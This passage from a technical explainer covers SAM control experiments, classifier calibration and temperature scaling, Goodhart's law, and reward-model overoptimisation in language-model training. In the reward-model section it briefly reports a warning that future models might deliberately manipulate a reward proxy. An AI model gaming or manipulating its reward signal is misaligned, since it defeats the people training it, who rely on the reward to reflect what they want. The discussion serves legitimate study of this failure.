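| SGD | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.7% |
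| SGD | 0 | 100.0% | 78.1% |
| SGD with larger random perturbations | 0 | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| SGD with larger random perturbations | 0.0002 | 88.3% | 81.6% |

The most basic control is a run without the penalty, tuned as carefully as the penalised run. SAM's advantage over SGD is 3.8 percentage points when both use the same weight decay, but 2.4 points when the comparison is with SGD without weight decay, which did better in this setup. The learning rate needs equally careful tuning, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it can affect both sharpness and test error.

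A random perturbation of equal size tests whether the uphill direction matters. Replacing the uphill direction with a random one removed the whole gain, so the direction did matter here. Foret and colleagues also found that uphill perturbations worked better than random ones of a fixed length.

But requiring equal length puts the random perturbation at a disadvantage. In a network with 11 million weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a small random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/3,300 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) reports that random perturbations need a much larger radius to be useful. A second control should therefore tune the size of the random perturbation too.

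When Han and colleagues did this, random perturbations with SAM's weight decay reached 81.6%, higher than SAM. Each perturbation had a typical length of about 200, compared with 0.09 for SAM. The result may be slightly inflated, because they chose the size from 60 settings using validation accuracy. It shows that a network can get a similar benefit without SAM's worst-case direction, but it doesn't rule out flatness as the cause, since training with random perturbations penalises the average rise in loss around the weights. The network trained with SAM fitted the training data almost perfectly, while the one trained with random perturbations got 12% of it wrong.

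The third control is to measure the same property in a way that the penalty did not target. For SAM, this could be the Hessian trace, the function part of the curvature or the rise in loss at a different radius. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained image classifiers. Those trained with SAM were more accurate than those trained with random perturbations when the noise was small, but less accurate when it was larger. A claim that SAM makes networks "flatter" therefore needs to specify the scale of the perturbation.

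Han and colleagues targeted the supposed cause more directly by penalising the curvature of the last layer in three ways, including the formula for R given earlier. The best result was 78.6%, only half a point above SGD without weight decay. This is some, but not strong, evidence against a simple curvature explanation, because the penalties covered only one layer and Han and colleagues tried few coefficients. A network can also lower R by becoming more confident, the same problem that arose in language models.

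Testing a rival explanation can also help. Gangavarapu and colleagues argue that SAM helps transformers by making them learn simple and complex features at more similar rates, though their mathematical analysis uses a simplified form of attention. They then tried to produce the same effect without SAM by giving language models more of the examples that a smaller model learned late in training. This improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by up to 18% in relative terms. The result shows that the change in data is useful, but not that SAM works for the same reason. Adding SAM to training on the altered data would be more informative. If SAM still gave its full benefit, learning features at more similar rates would probably not be the main explanation.

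## Correcting a model's confidence after training or during it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Ordinary training often produces overconfident networks. Practitioners can correct this by adjusting the probabilities after training or by changing the loss used during training, which makes it unusually easy to compare the two approaches directly. For image classifiers, ordinary training followed by an adjustment with a single parameter often does as well as losses designed to prevent overconfidence, or better. The case for changing the loss is stronger when the data will change or when the model's stated confidence contains no useful information.

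### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

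| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 100 | 52% | 46% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80–100% | 700 | 95% | 86% | 9 | 6.3 |

The ECE is 8.9%, but it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the predictions in the top bin have 90% confidence and are all correct, while the other half have 100% confidence and are correct 72% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are still 95% and 86%, but putting the two halves in separate bins would give gaps of 10 and 28 points and raise the ECE to 15.9%. A single bin gives a lower ECE because underconfidence in one half partly cancels overconfidence in the other.

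Very narrow bins can instead make ECE too high, because each bin holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically differ from 80% by about 3 points by chance, and ECE counts that difference as error. This matters most for well-calibrated models, which have little real error to measure. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured the calibration of 117,702 image classifiers with between 5 and 500 bins. After they corrected the models' confidence, the typical ECE roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the model rankings at those two settings barely agreed.

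### Why a calibrated model can be useless

If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell one patient from another. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) included such a model among 21 classifiers for tabular data. It had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE, but on log loss only three of the other classifiers tended to do worse.

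Proper scoring rules avoid this problem by comparing each predicted probability with what happened. The Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the same as the cross-entropy loss used in training. Lower scores are better for both.

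A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. For an event with true probability p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. Some reasonable-looking scores, such as the absolute error |q − y|, are not proper. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when the forecaster reports q = 1.

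Now suppose a better model correctly assigns an 80% risk to a third of the patients and a 5% risk to the rest, which also averages 30%. Both models have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score is 0.21 for the base-rate model and 0.085 for the better one. If the better model were overconfident and predicted 95% and 2% instead, its score would rise to 0.093.

The extra 0.008 is calibration error, and the remaining 0.085 is refinement error, which reflects how well the model separates cases. Methods that correct probabilities after training can't reduce refinement error, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of such methods. They can increase it, for example by replacing both risks with 30%. Berta and colleagues therefore judge a correction by how much it lowers a proper score. Any improvement must come from better calibration, and lost information counts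 against the correction.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

To turn its class scores, called logits, into probabilities, a classifier exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number, T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as the simplest and often the most effective of the corrections it tested. Here is its effect on one image:

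| Class | Logit | Probability | Logit after dividing by T = 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 84% | 2 | 63% |
| Dog | 2 | 11% | 1 | 23% |
| Fox | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 14% |

A T above 1 reduces confidence, and a T below 1 increases it. To choose T, a practitioner runs the network on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples it didn't train on, and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss. Suppose a two-class model always gives the winning class a logit 3 higher than the other, which means 95% confidence, but is right on only 82% of the calibration set. The log loss is lowest when the confidence is also 82%, which requires a T of about 2. In a real network the logits vary, so T is a compromise across examples.

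Fitting T on the training data could make the problem worse. A network that gets almost every training example right often looks underconfident on those examples, so the fitted T may be below 1.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. In a two-class problem, it also doesn't change the ranking of predictions by confidence, so it can't make likely mistakes easier to pick out. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for that purpose.

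Findings differ on how large the calibration set needs to be. *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) found that a small one was enough. *Attended Temperature Scaling* (Mozafari, 2018) found that temperature scaling worked poorly when the set was small or had wrong labels, and that it was less effective for very accurate networks. The last result is probably because such networks make few mistakes to learn from, about one per 100 examples at 99% accuracy.

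A T fitted to one kind of data may also be wrong for another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose for every model as the data moved further from the training data. In *Calibration in One Go* (2026), Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera trained a network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers and then tested it on rotated digits. The network recognised 47% of them. Temperature scaling lowered its log loss from 5.29 to 3.05, which is still worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a 10% probability.

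### Losses that discourage overconfidence

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimised it over all possible data would be calibrated. But training uses a limited set of examples, and a network that already classifies them all correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

Label smoothing limits a model's confidence during training by changing the targets. The target for the correct class becomes 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and the target for each other class becomes ε/K instead of 0, where K is the number of classes and ε sets the strength. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is about 4.5 above the others, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

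Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct class and γ sets the strength of the weighting. With γ = 3, the multiplier is 0.125 when p is 50% but only 0.001 when p is 90%. Examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore have little effect on training.

Neither loss is a proper score. If the true probability of a class is 99%, label smoothing with the settings above is minimised by predicting 90.1%. If the true probability is 90% in a two-class problem, focal loss with γ = 1 is minimised by predicting about 77%. This underconfidence is meant to offset the overconfidence that comes from overfitting, and the network ends up calibrated only if the two roughly cancel. The right strength therefore depends on the problem. Wang and colleagues found that it varied widely between datasets and fell as more training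 data made the network more accurate.

The ECE is hard to penalise directly during training because predictions jump between bins and between right and wrong, which leaves it without a useful gradient. Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, developed a smooth approximation, but they didn't expect adding it to the training loss to help, because networks are usually well calibrated on their training data. The penalty could even do harm, because a network that gets every training example right can reach zero calibration error on them only by being 100% confident.

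Results with MMCE, another smooth calibration penalty, support their view. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the ECE was 4.36% with MMCE and 4.23% with plain cross-entropy. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, where the ECE was 2.47% with MMCE and 2.36% with plain cross-entropy.

Bohdal and colleagues instead measured their approximate ECE on a separate tenth of the data and used it to adjust the strength of label smoothing during training. In the same experiment, this gave an ECE of 1.37%, compared with 3.63% for label smoothing at a fixed strength. But training on the Brier score gave 1.23% without needing the separate data or the adjustment.

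### Comparing models before and after correction

Wang and colleagues trained networks with different losses on four datasets and then applied temperature scaling to all of them. These are the ECEs, in per cent, before and after the correction:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
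| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Cross-entropy was the worst of the three losses on every dataset before correction and the best afterwards, though two of its leads are too small to mean much. Focal loss also reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points on the newsgroup posts. A fourth method, which penalises the size of the logits, beat cross-entropy after correction on the newsgroup posts, at 2.71%.

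They argue that this happens because these penalties remove information about how hard each example is. Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard, and a network is right on 99% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. Ordinary training might produce confidences of 99.99% and 90%, and a temperature of 2 would correct both. Label smoothing might produce 90% and 84%. The average confidence would then match the average accuracy, but no single temperature could raise the 90% to 99% and lower the 84% to 75%.

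However, Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its ECE on the test data before correction. This makes the penalties look better before correction but may put them at a disadvantage afterwards, when a weaker penalty might have worked better. The results show that tuning a penalty for uncorrected calibration can be a mistake, but they do not show that every penalty makes the corrected model worse.

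Some changes to training do help even after correction. Tan and colleagues compared many methods on CIFAR-10, including these:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8% | 2.36% | 1.06% |
| Focal loss | 95.9% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.9% | 1.91% | 0.41% |
| SAM | 96.9% | 0.86% | 0.52% |

SAM improved both calibration and accuracy here, although it may have made language models overconfident. BatchEnsemble, which combines several networks that share most of their weights, looked worse than focal loss before correction, but afterwards its error was less than half that of focal loss.

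The same problem arises when choosing an architecture. Tao and colleagues compared 6,466 architectures on CIFAR-10 in one part of their study and found almost no correlation between ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling, so the first ranking was almost useless for predicting the second. Measurement noise may explain part of the weak correlation, because the errors after scaling were small and sensitive to the number of bins.

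### Evidence from regression and tabular data

A regression model that predicts a range of possible values is calibrated if, for example, the outcome falls below its predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, compared four corrections applied after training with four penalties applied during it, on 57 tabular datasets. The corrections gave significantly better calibration, but the penalties usually did better on a proper score for the whole predicted distribution, which rewards precise predictions as well as calibration.

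Some of this difference comes from how Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the penalty strengths. They picked the strength with the lowest calibration error on validation data among those that worsened the proper score by no more than 10%. The corrections had no such limit. For one of the three kinds of model, a correction was better on both measures. Combining a penalty with a correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it worsened the proper scores.

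CalArena doesn't test training penalties, but its nearly 2,000 experiments show where correction is worthwhile. Berta and colleagues report each method's win rate, the share of rival methods it beats on the Brier score. For image classifiers, leaving the model uncorrected had a win rate below 0.2, so correction usually helped. For older kinds of two-class tabular models, leaving them uncorrected had a win rate of about 0.5, and even the best correction reached only about 0.6.

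In CalArena, matrix scaling with suitable penalties on its parameters ranked first for problems with more than two classes, ahead of temperature scaling. Matrix scaling is more flexible because it can adjust each class's probability using all the others, but with 100 classes it has to fit 10,100 parameters. Without the penalties, it overfitted and hardly beat temperature scaling, so a correction fitted after training may need its own regulariser. Unlike temperature scaling, matrix scaling can also change the predicted class, so its effect on accuracy needs checking.

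Methods that replace each probability with the average for its bin had good ECEs but often worsened the Brier score. Someone choosing a correction by ECE might therefore pick one that makes the predictions worse.

Correction can also harm a model that is already good. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that three of the strongest tabular models generally had a better log loss without it. This may be partly because the corrected models had fewer training examples, since the calibration set was taken out of the training data.

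### Training the correction with the network

*Calibration in One Go* proposes a way to avoid setting data aside. Kalampalikis and colleagues train the correction together with the network on the same data and loss, but give the correction a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, the network's own final layer serves as the correction, so the only change to ordinary training is that this layer learns more slowly. These are their log losses on ordinary test data for a ResNet-101:

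| Dataset | No correction | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling | Slower final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 1.08 |

Much of the impressive improvement on CIFAR-100 probably comes from better classification. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5%, and temperature scaling can't raise accuracy. The baseline may also have been weak, since Wang and colleagues reached 64.6% with a much smaller ResNet-32. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the slower final layer and temperature scaling gave the same log loss, 0.76. A more useful test for a practitioner would apply temperature scaling to both networks, because the one with the slower final layer might improve further.

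Label smoothing had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on rotated house numbers and on corrupted versions of the two CIFAR datasets (2.19 against 3.05, 1.03 against 1.19, and 2.54 against 3.32), but its Brier score was clearly better only on corrupted CIFAR-100. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, so label smoothing probably helps mainly by preventing the worst of them. The slower final layer had a higher log loss than label smoothing on all three datasets.

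### Training language models to state their confidence

Language models can state their confidence in words, but common training methods give them little reason to do so accurately. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, they often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and gave it the reward

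c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which earns p², so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an expected −0.24 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, the 60% answer earns 0.36. If the log loss replaced the Brier term, the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more, even with the reward for correctness, because the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07.

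They trained a model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, after removing some of the passages to make some answers uncertain. For a correction after training, they used a second model of the same size to predict whether the first model's answers were right:

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | Brier score, six other datasets |
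|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then second model | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was similar, at 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the Brier term. The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, not far above the 0.21 obtained with the Brier term. Still, the confidences trained with the Brier term distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Those trained with the right-or-wrong reward did not, so rescaling them would not have made them useful.

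Training with the Brier term wasn't always better than correction with a second model. On mathematics problems, both approaches had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better and had a Brier score of 0.15 rather than 0.17. Using a second model roughly doubles the computation, though, since two large models have to run. Training with the Brier term still gave a high ECE, 0.21, on the six other datasets, so a model trained this way needs checking on new kinds of questions.

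Developers can also use a proper score without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes language models directly on a version of the Brier score for the words that express confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends this kind of direct training when developers know the right answer to each question, because reinforcement learning can reach the same optimum but adds random noise.

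A well-designed proper score is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than the ECE, because a model can't get the best value by always predicting the base rate. But a proper score doesn't prevent overfitting. Networks trained on cross-entropy, which is a proper score, still become overconfident on new data.

### When to correct and when to train

A sensible default is to train with the ordinary loss and correct the probabilities afterwards, if there are enough labelled examples resembling the data the model will receive. Temperature scaling takes little computation and can't reduce accuracy. More flexible corrections are worth trying when there are many classes and a large calibration set. If no correction lowers the log loss or Brier score on fresh data, the probabilities are better left alone.

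Training for calibration makes more sense when suitable calibration data are unavailable or when the data are likely to change in ways the calibration set doesn't represent. It is also worth considering when a model's confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since rescaling can't add the missing information. A proper scoring rule is a safer training target than label smoothing or focal loss, which need their strength tuned to each problem. That tuning should score the model after applying any correction it will have in use.

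The same rule applies to choosing between models. A practitioner should give each candidate the correction it would have in deployment, fitted on the same calibration set, and then compare accuracy and a proper score on fresh test data. In the CIFAR-10 results above, a practitioner who planned to use temperature scaling but compared uncorrected ECEs would have chosen focal loss over BatchEnsemble and ended up with more than twice the calibration error after scaling. If a model will run without a correction, the practitioner should use its uncorrected scores.

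## Why a measure weakens when it is optimised

SAM cut the curvature of a language model by three quarters but slightly raised its loss, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The law's better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that used to move in step with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the banks targeted the quantity (*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). Goodhart's own version was that a pattern seen in past data usually breaks down when people rely on it to control something.

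A measure can stay useful when it is optimised, and most of machine learning relies on this. Ordinary training optimises the training loss, which is only a stand-in for the loss on new data, and it usually works. How much a measure weakens depends on what its errors are like and how hard someone optimises it.

### The best of a hundred models

Let G be what a practitioner wants, such as accuracy on all future data, and let M be a measure of it:

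M = G + error

Suppose G and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone measures 100 finished models and keeps the one with the highest M.

The variances add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winner's reading therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To find the winner's G, note that G and the error have the same distribution and contribute to M in the same way. On average, each accounts for half of any given reading, so the winner's expected G is about 1.8. If the two variances differ, the general rule is

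expected G, given M = m: m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(error)]

Selecting by M clearly helps. A model picked at random has an expected G of 0, and choosing by G itself would give 2.5 on average. Choosing by M achieves 71% of that possible gain, but the winner's reading overstates the gain achieved by a factor of two. Measuring the winner again, with an independent error, would give about 1.8 on average.

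M is also less informative about G among the models that score well on M. Their correlation is 0.71 across all models but 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, with normal errors, this correlation tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

### When large errors are more common

Normal errors are rarely very large, but real measurements sometimes fail badly. For example, a few test answers may leak into one model's training data. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a fault of this kind, which adds 20 to its reading and has nothing to do with its quality:

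| Models compared | Winner's expected M, no faults | Winner's expected G, no faults | Winner's expected G, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

If the measure never gave faulty readings, comparing more models would always help. When it occasionally does, the winner of 1,000 models is worse on average than the winner of 10, because the larger search has probably found a faulty reading. A small validation study would probably contain no faulty readings, so they hardly affect the correlation it would show.

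El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results of this kind. When G lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops improving G, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, G rises at first and then falls back towards the average for unselected models. M and G become negatively correlated among the top models, which is a strong Goodhart's law.

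The correlation is negative because a worse model needs a larger error to pass the same threshold, and power-law errors that pass a high threshold tend to pass it by a wide margin. If the density of errors falls as the fourth power of their size and the threshold for M is 10, the models that pass have an average M of 14.5 when G = 1 and 15 when G = 0.

The tail of the goal G matters too. If G and the error both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation between M and G among the top models tends to 1 as selection gets stricter, so M becomes a better guide to G.

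A high correlation on ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that a measure will remain useful under heavy optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with power-law errors and a bounded goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, as can selecting fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. In the example with normally distributed errors, selecting the top 1% worked well with a correlation of only 0.71.

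These results mostly assume that the error is independent of G. When it is not, optimising M can make G fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error always has the same mean and variance but its tail is heaviest for the worst models. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), gives a formalisation that does not require independence.

### Four mechanisms

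Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

| Mechanism | What happens | Neural-network example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high readings also selects lucky errors | The checkpoint with the best validation score does less well on new data |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases unlike those used to validate the measure | A model trained to please a scorer that likes longer answers produces answers that are far too long |
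| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | Rescaling the weights (8, 0.5) to (2, 2) lowers their norm but changes no output |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A developer trains a model on a leaderboard's test questions |

The example of 100 models is purely regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. It is fairly harmless when the errors are normally distributed, since a higher reading still means a higher expected G.

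Extremal failures can reverse the relationship between a measure M and the goal G. Suppose G = M − M²/10, and someone validates M on models with readings between 0 and 1. In that range G rises almost in line with M, from 0 to 0.9. But G peaks at 2.5 when M is 5, returns to 0 when M is 10, and is negative after that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

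Choosing among existing models can cause regressional and extremal failures, but causal failures occur only when someone intervenes. This is one reason a quantity can be good for ranking finished networks but bad as a penalty. For example, a penalty can lower the weight norm without changing whatever made small norms correlate with good generalisation.

### From one look to a gradient

Measuring one finished model does not optimise it to score well. The measurement error may be large, but it is as likely to make the model look worse as better.

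Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score mildly optimises that score. Suppose 50 checkpoints have an average accuracy of 90%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A validation set of 1,000 examples adds a random error of about 0.95 points to each score. If those errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would appear 2.2 points better than average but would be only 0.2 points better. In practice, checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so chance contributes less to the highest scorer's apparent lead.

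A hyperparameter search usually compares models that differ more, so their real quality also varies more. However, it can also reach settings where nobody has validated the measure. Searching for the lowest sharpness when fine-tuning CLIP, for example, would tend to favour models that do worse on unfamiliar images. Searches also often use earlier scores to choose which settings to try next, so they can exploit the measure's errors more efficiently than a single comparison of the same number of models.

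Following the gradient of a measure can raise it far more than random sampling can. Suppose a network has 11 million weights, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the measure is a linear function of the weights with a standard deviation of 1. Finding a network with a reading of at least 20 by random sampling would take more than 10⁸⁸ attempts on average. Following the gradient reaches 20 by moving the weights a distance of about 20, which is roughly 0.6% of the typical length of the weight vector.

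If G were also linear in the weights, it would keep its usual share of the measure's gain however far the gradient moved the weights. Real measures are at best roughly linear over short distances, so following the gradient can easily produce a network with a reading that no ordinary network has had. The gradient also changes the weights in whatever way improves the reading fastest. For example, SAM lowered a language model's curvature mainly by reducing the part that depends on the model's confidence.

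### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation against such a model goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on data labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

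They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which reflects how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

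- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually.

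Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward declined. Penalising the KL divergence during reinforcement learning affected the gold reward much as stopping early did, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

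If the proxy's errors had been purely regressional and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy's score instead of falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, as the optimised answers became unlike those the proxy had learned from. They did not expect adversarial failures from the models of 2022, but warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

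*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without an explicit proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal, and the average gain over the original model is at most

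σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pN)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, N is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula follows from the same kind of selection as picking the best of 100 models, because the largest of n standard normal draws averages roughly √(2 ln n) when n is large. A KL divergence of K allows about as much gain as choosing the best of e^K answers. But N comparisons cover at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN are relevant, so the data cannot support more gain than choosing the best of those 2pN.

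They tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion weights, varying the number of comparisons, N, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln N) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, while one based on √N explained 80.3%. A curve based on ln N explained almost as much as the best one, 99.0%, so the very slow growth is more certain than the square root. In the simplest form of the law, increasing N from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

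The practical advice is to let K grow in line with ln(pN), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice is more useful for scaling up a budget than for choosing its initial value. The bound limits the best achievable reward but does not determine how quickly reward falls after the peak.

### Deciding when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts, using small simulated tasks such as moving around a grid. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first but fell with further optimisation. The researchers also derived a rule for when to stop optimising that does not require measuring the true reward.

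"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents each possible behaviour as a point in a space where the proxy reward and the true reward each increase at a constant rate in a fixed direction. The available behaviours fill a region with flat faces. Optimisation first moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

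Suppose the slopes of the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle of at most θ, and the current direction of movement makes an angle φ with the proxy's slope. In the worst case, that direction makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward's slope, so the true reward can start falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, which equals sin θ when φ + θ is 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when the gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, optimisation stops when the gain drops below half its maximum.

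The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it stopped so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, and the guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds that limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. With enough of these judgements, a practitioner could also plot the true reward and stop when it peaks.

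### Reusing a test set

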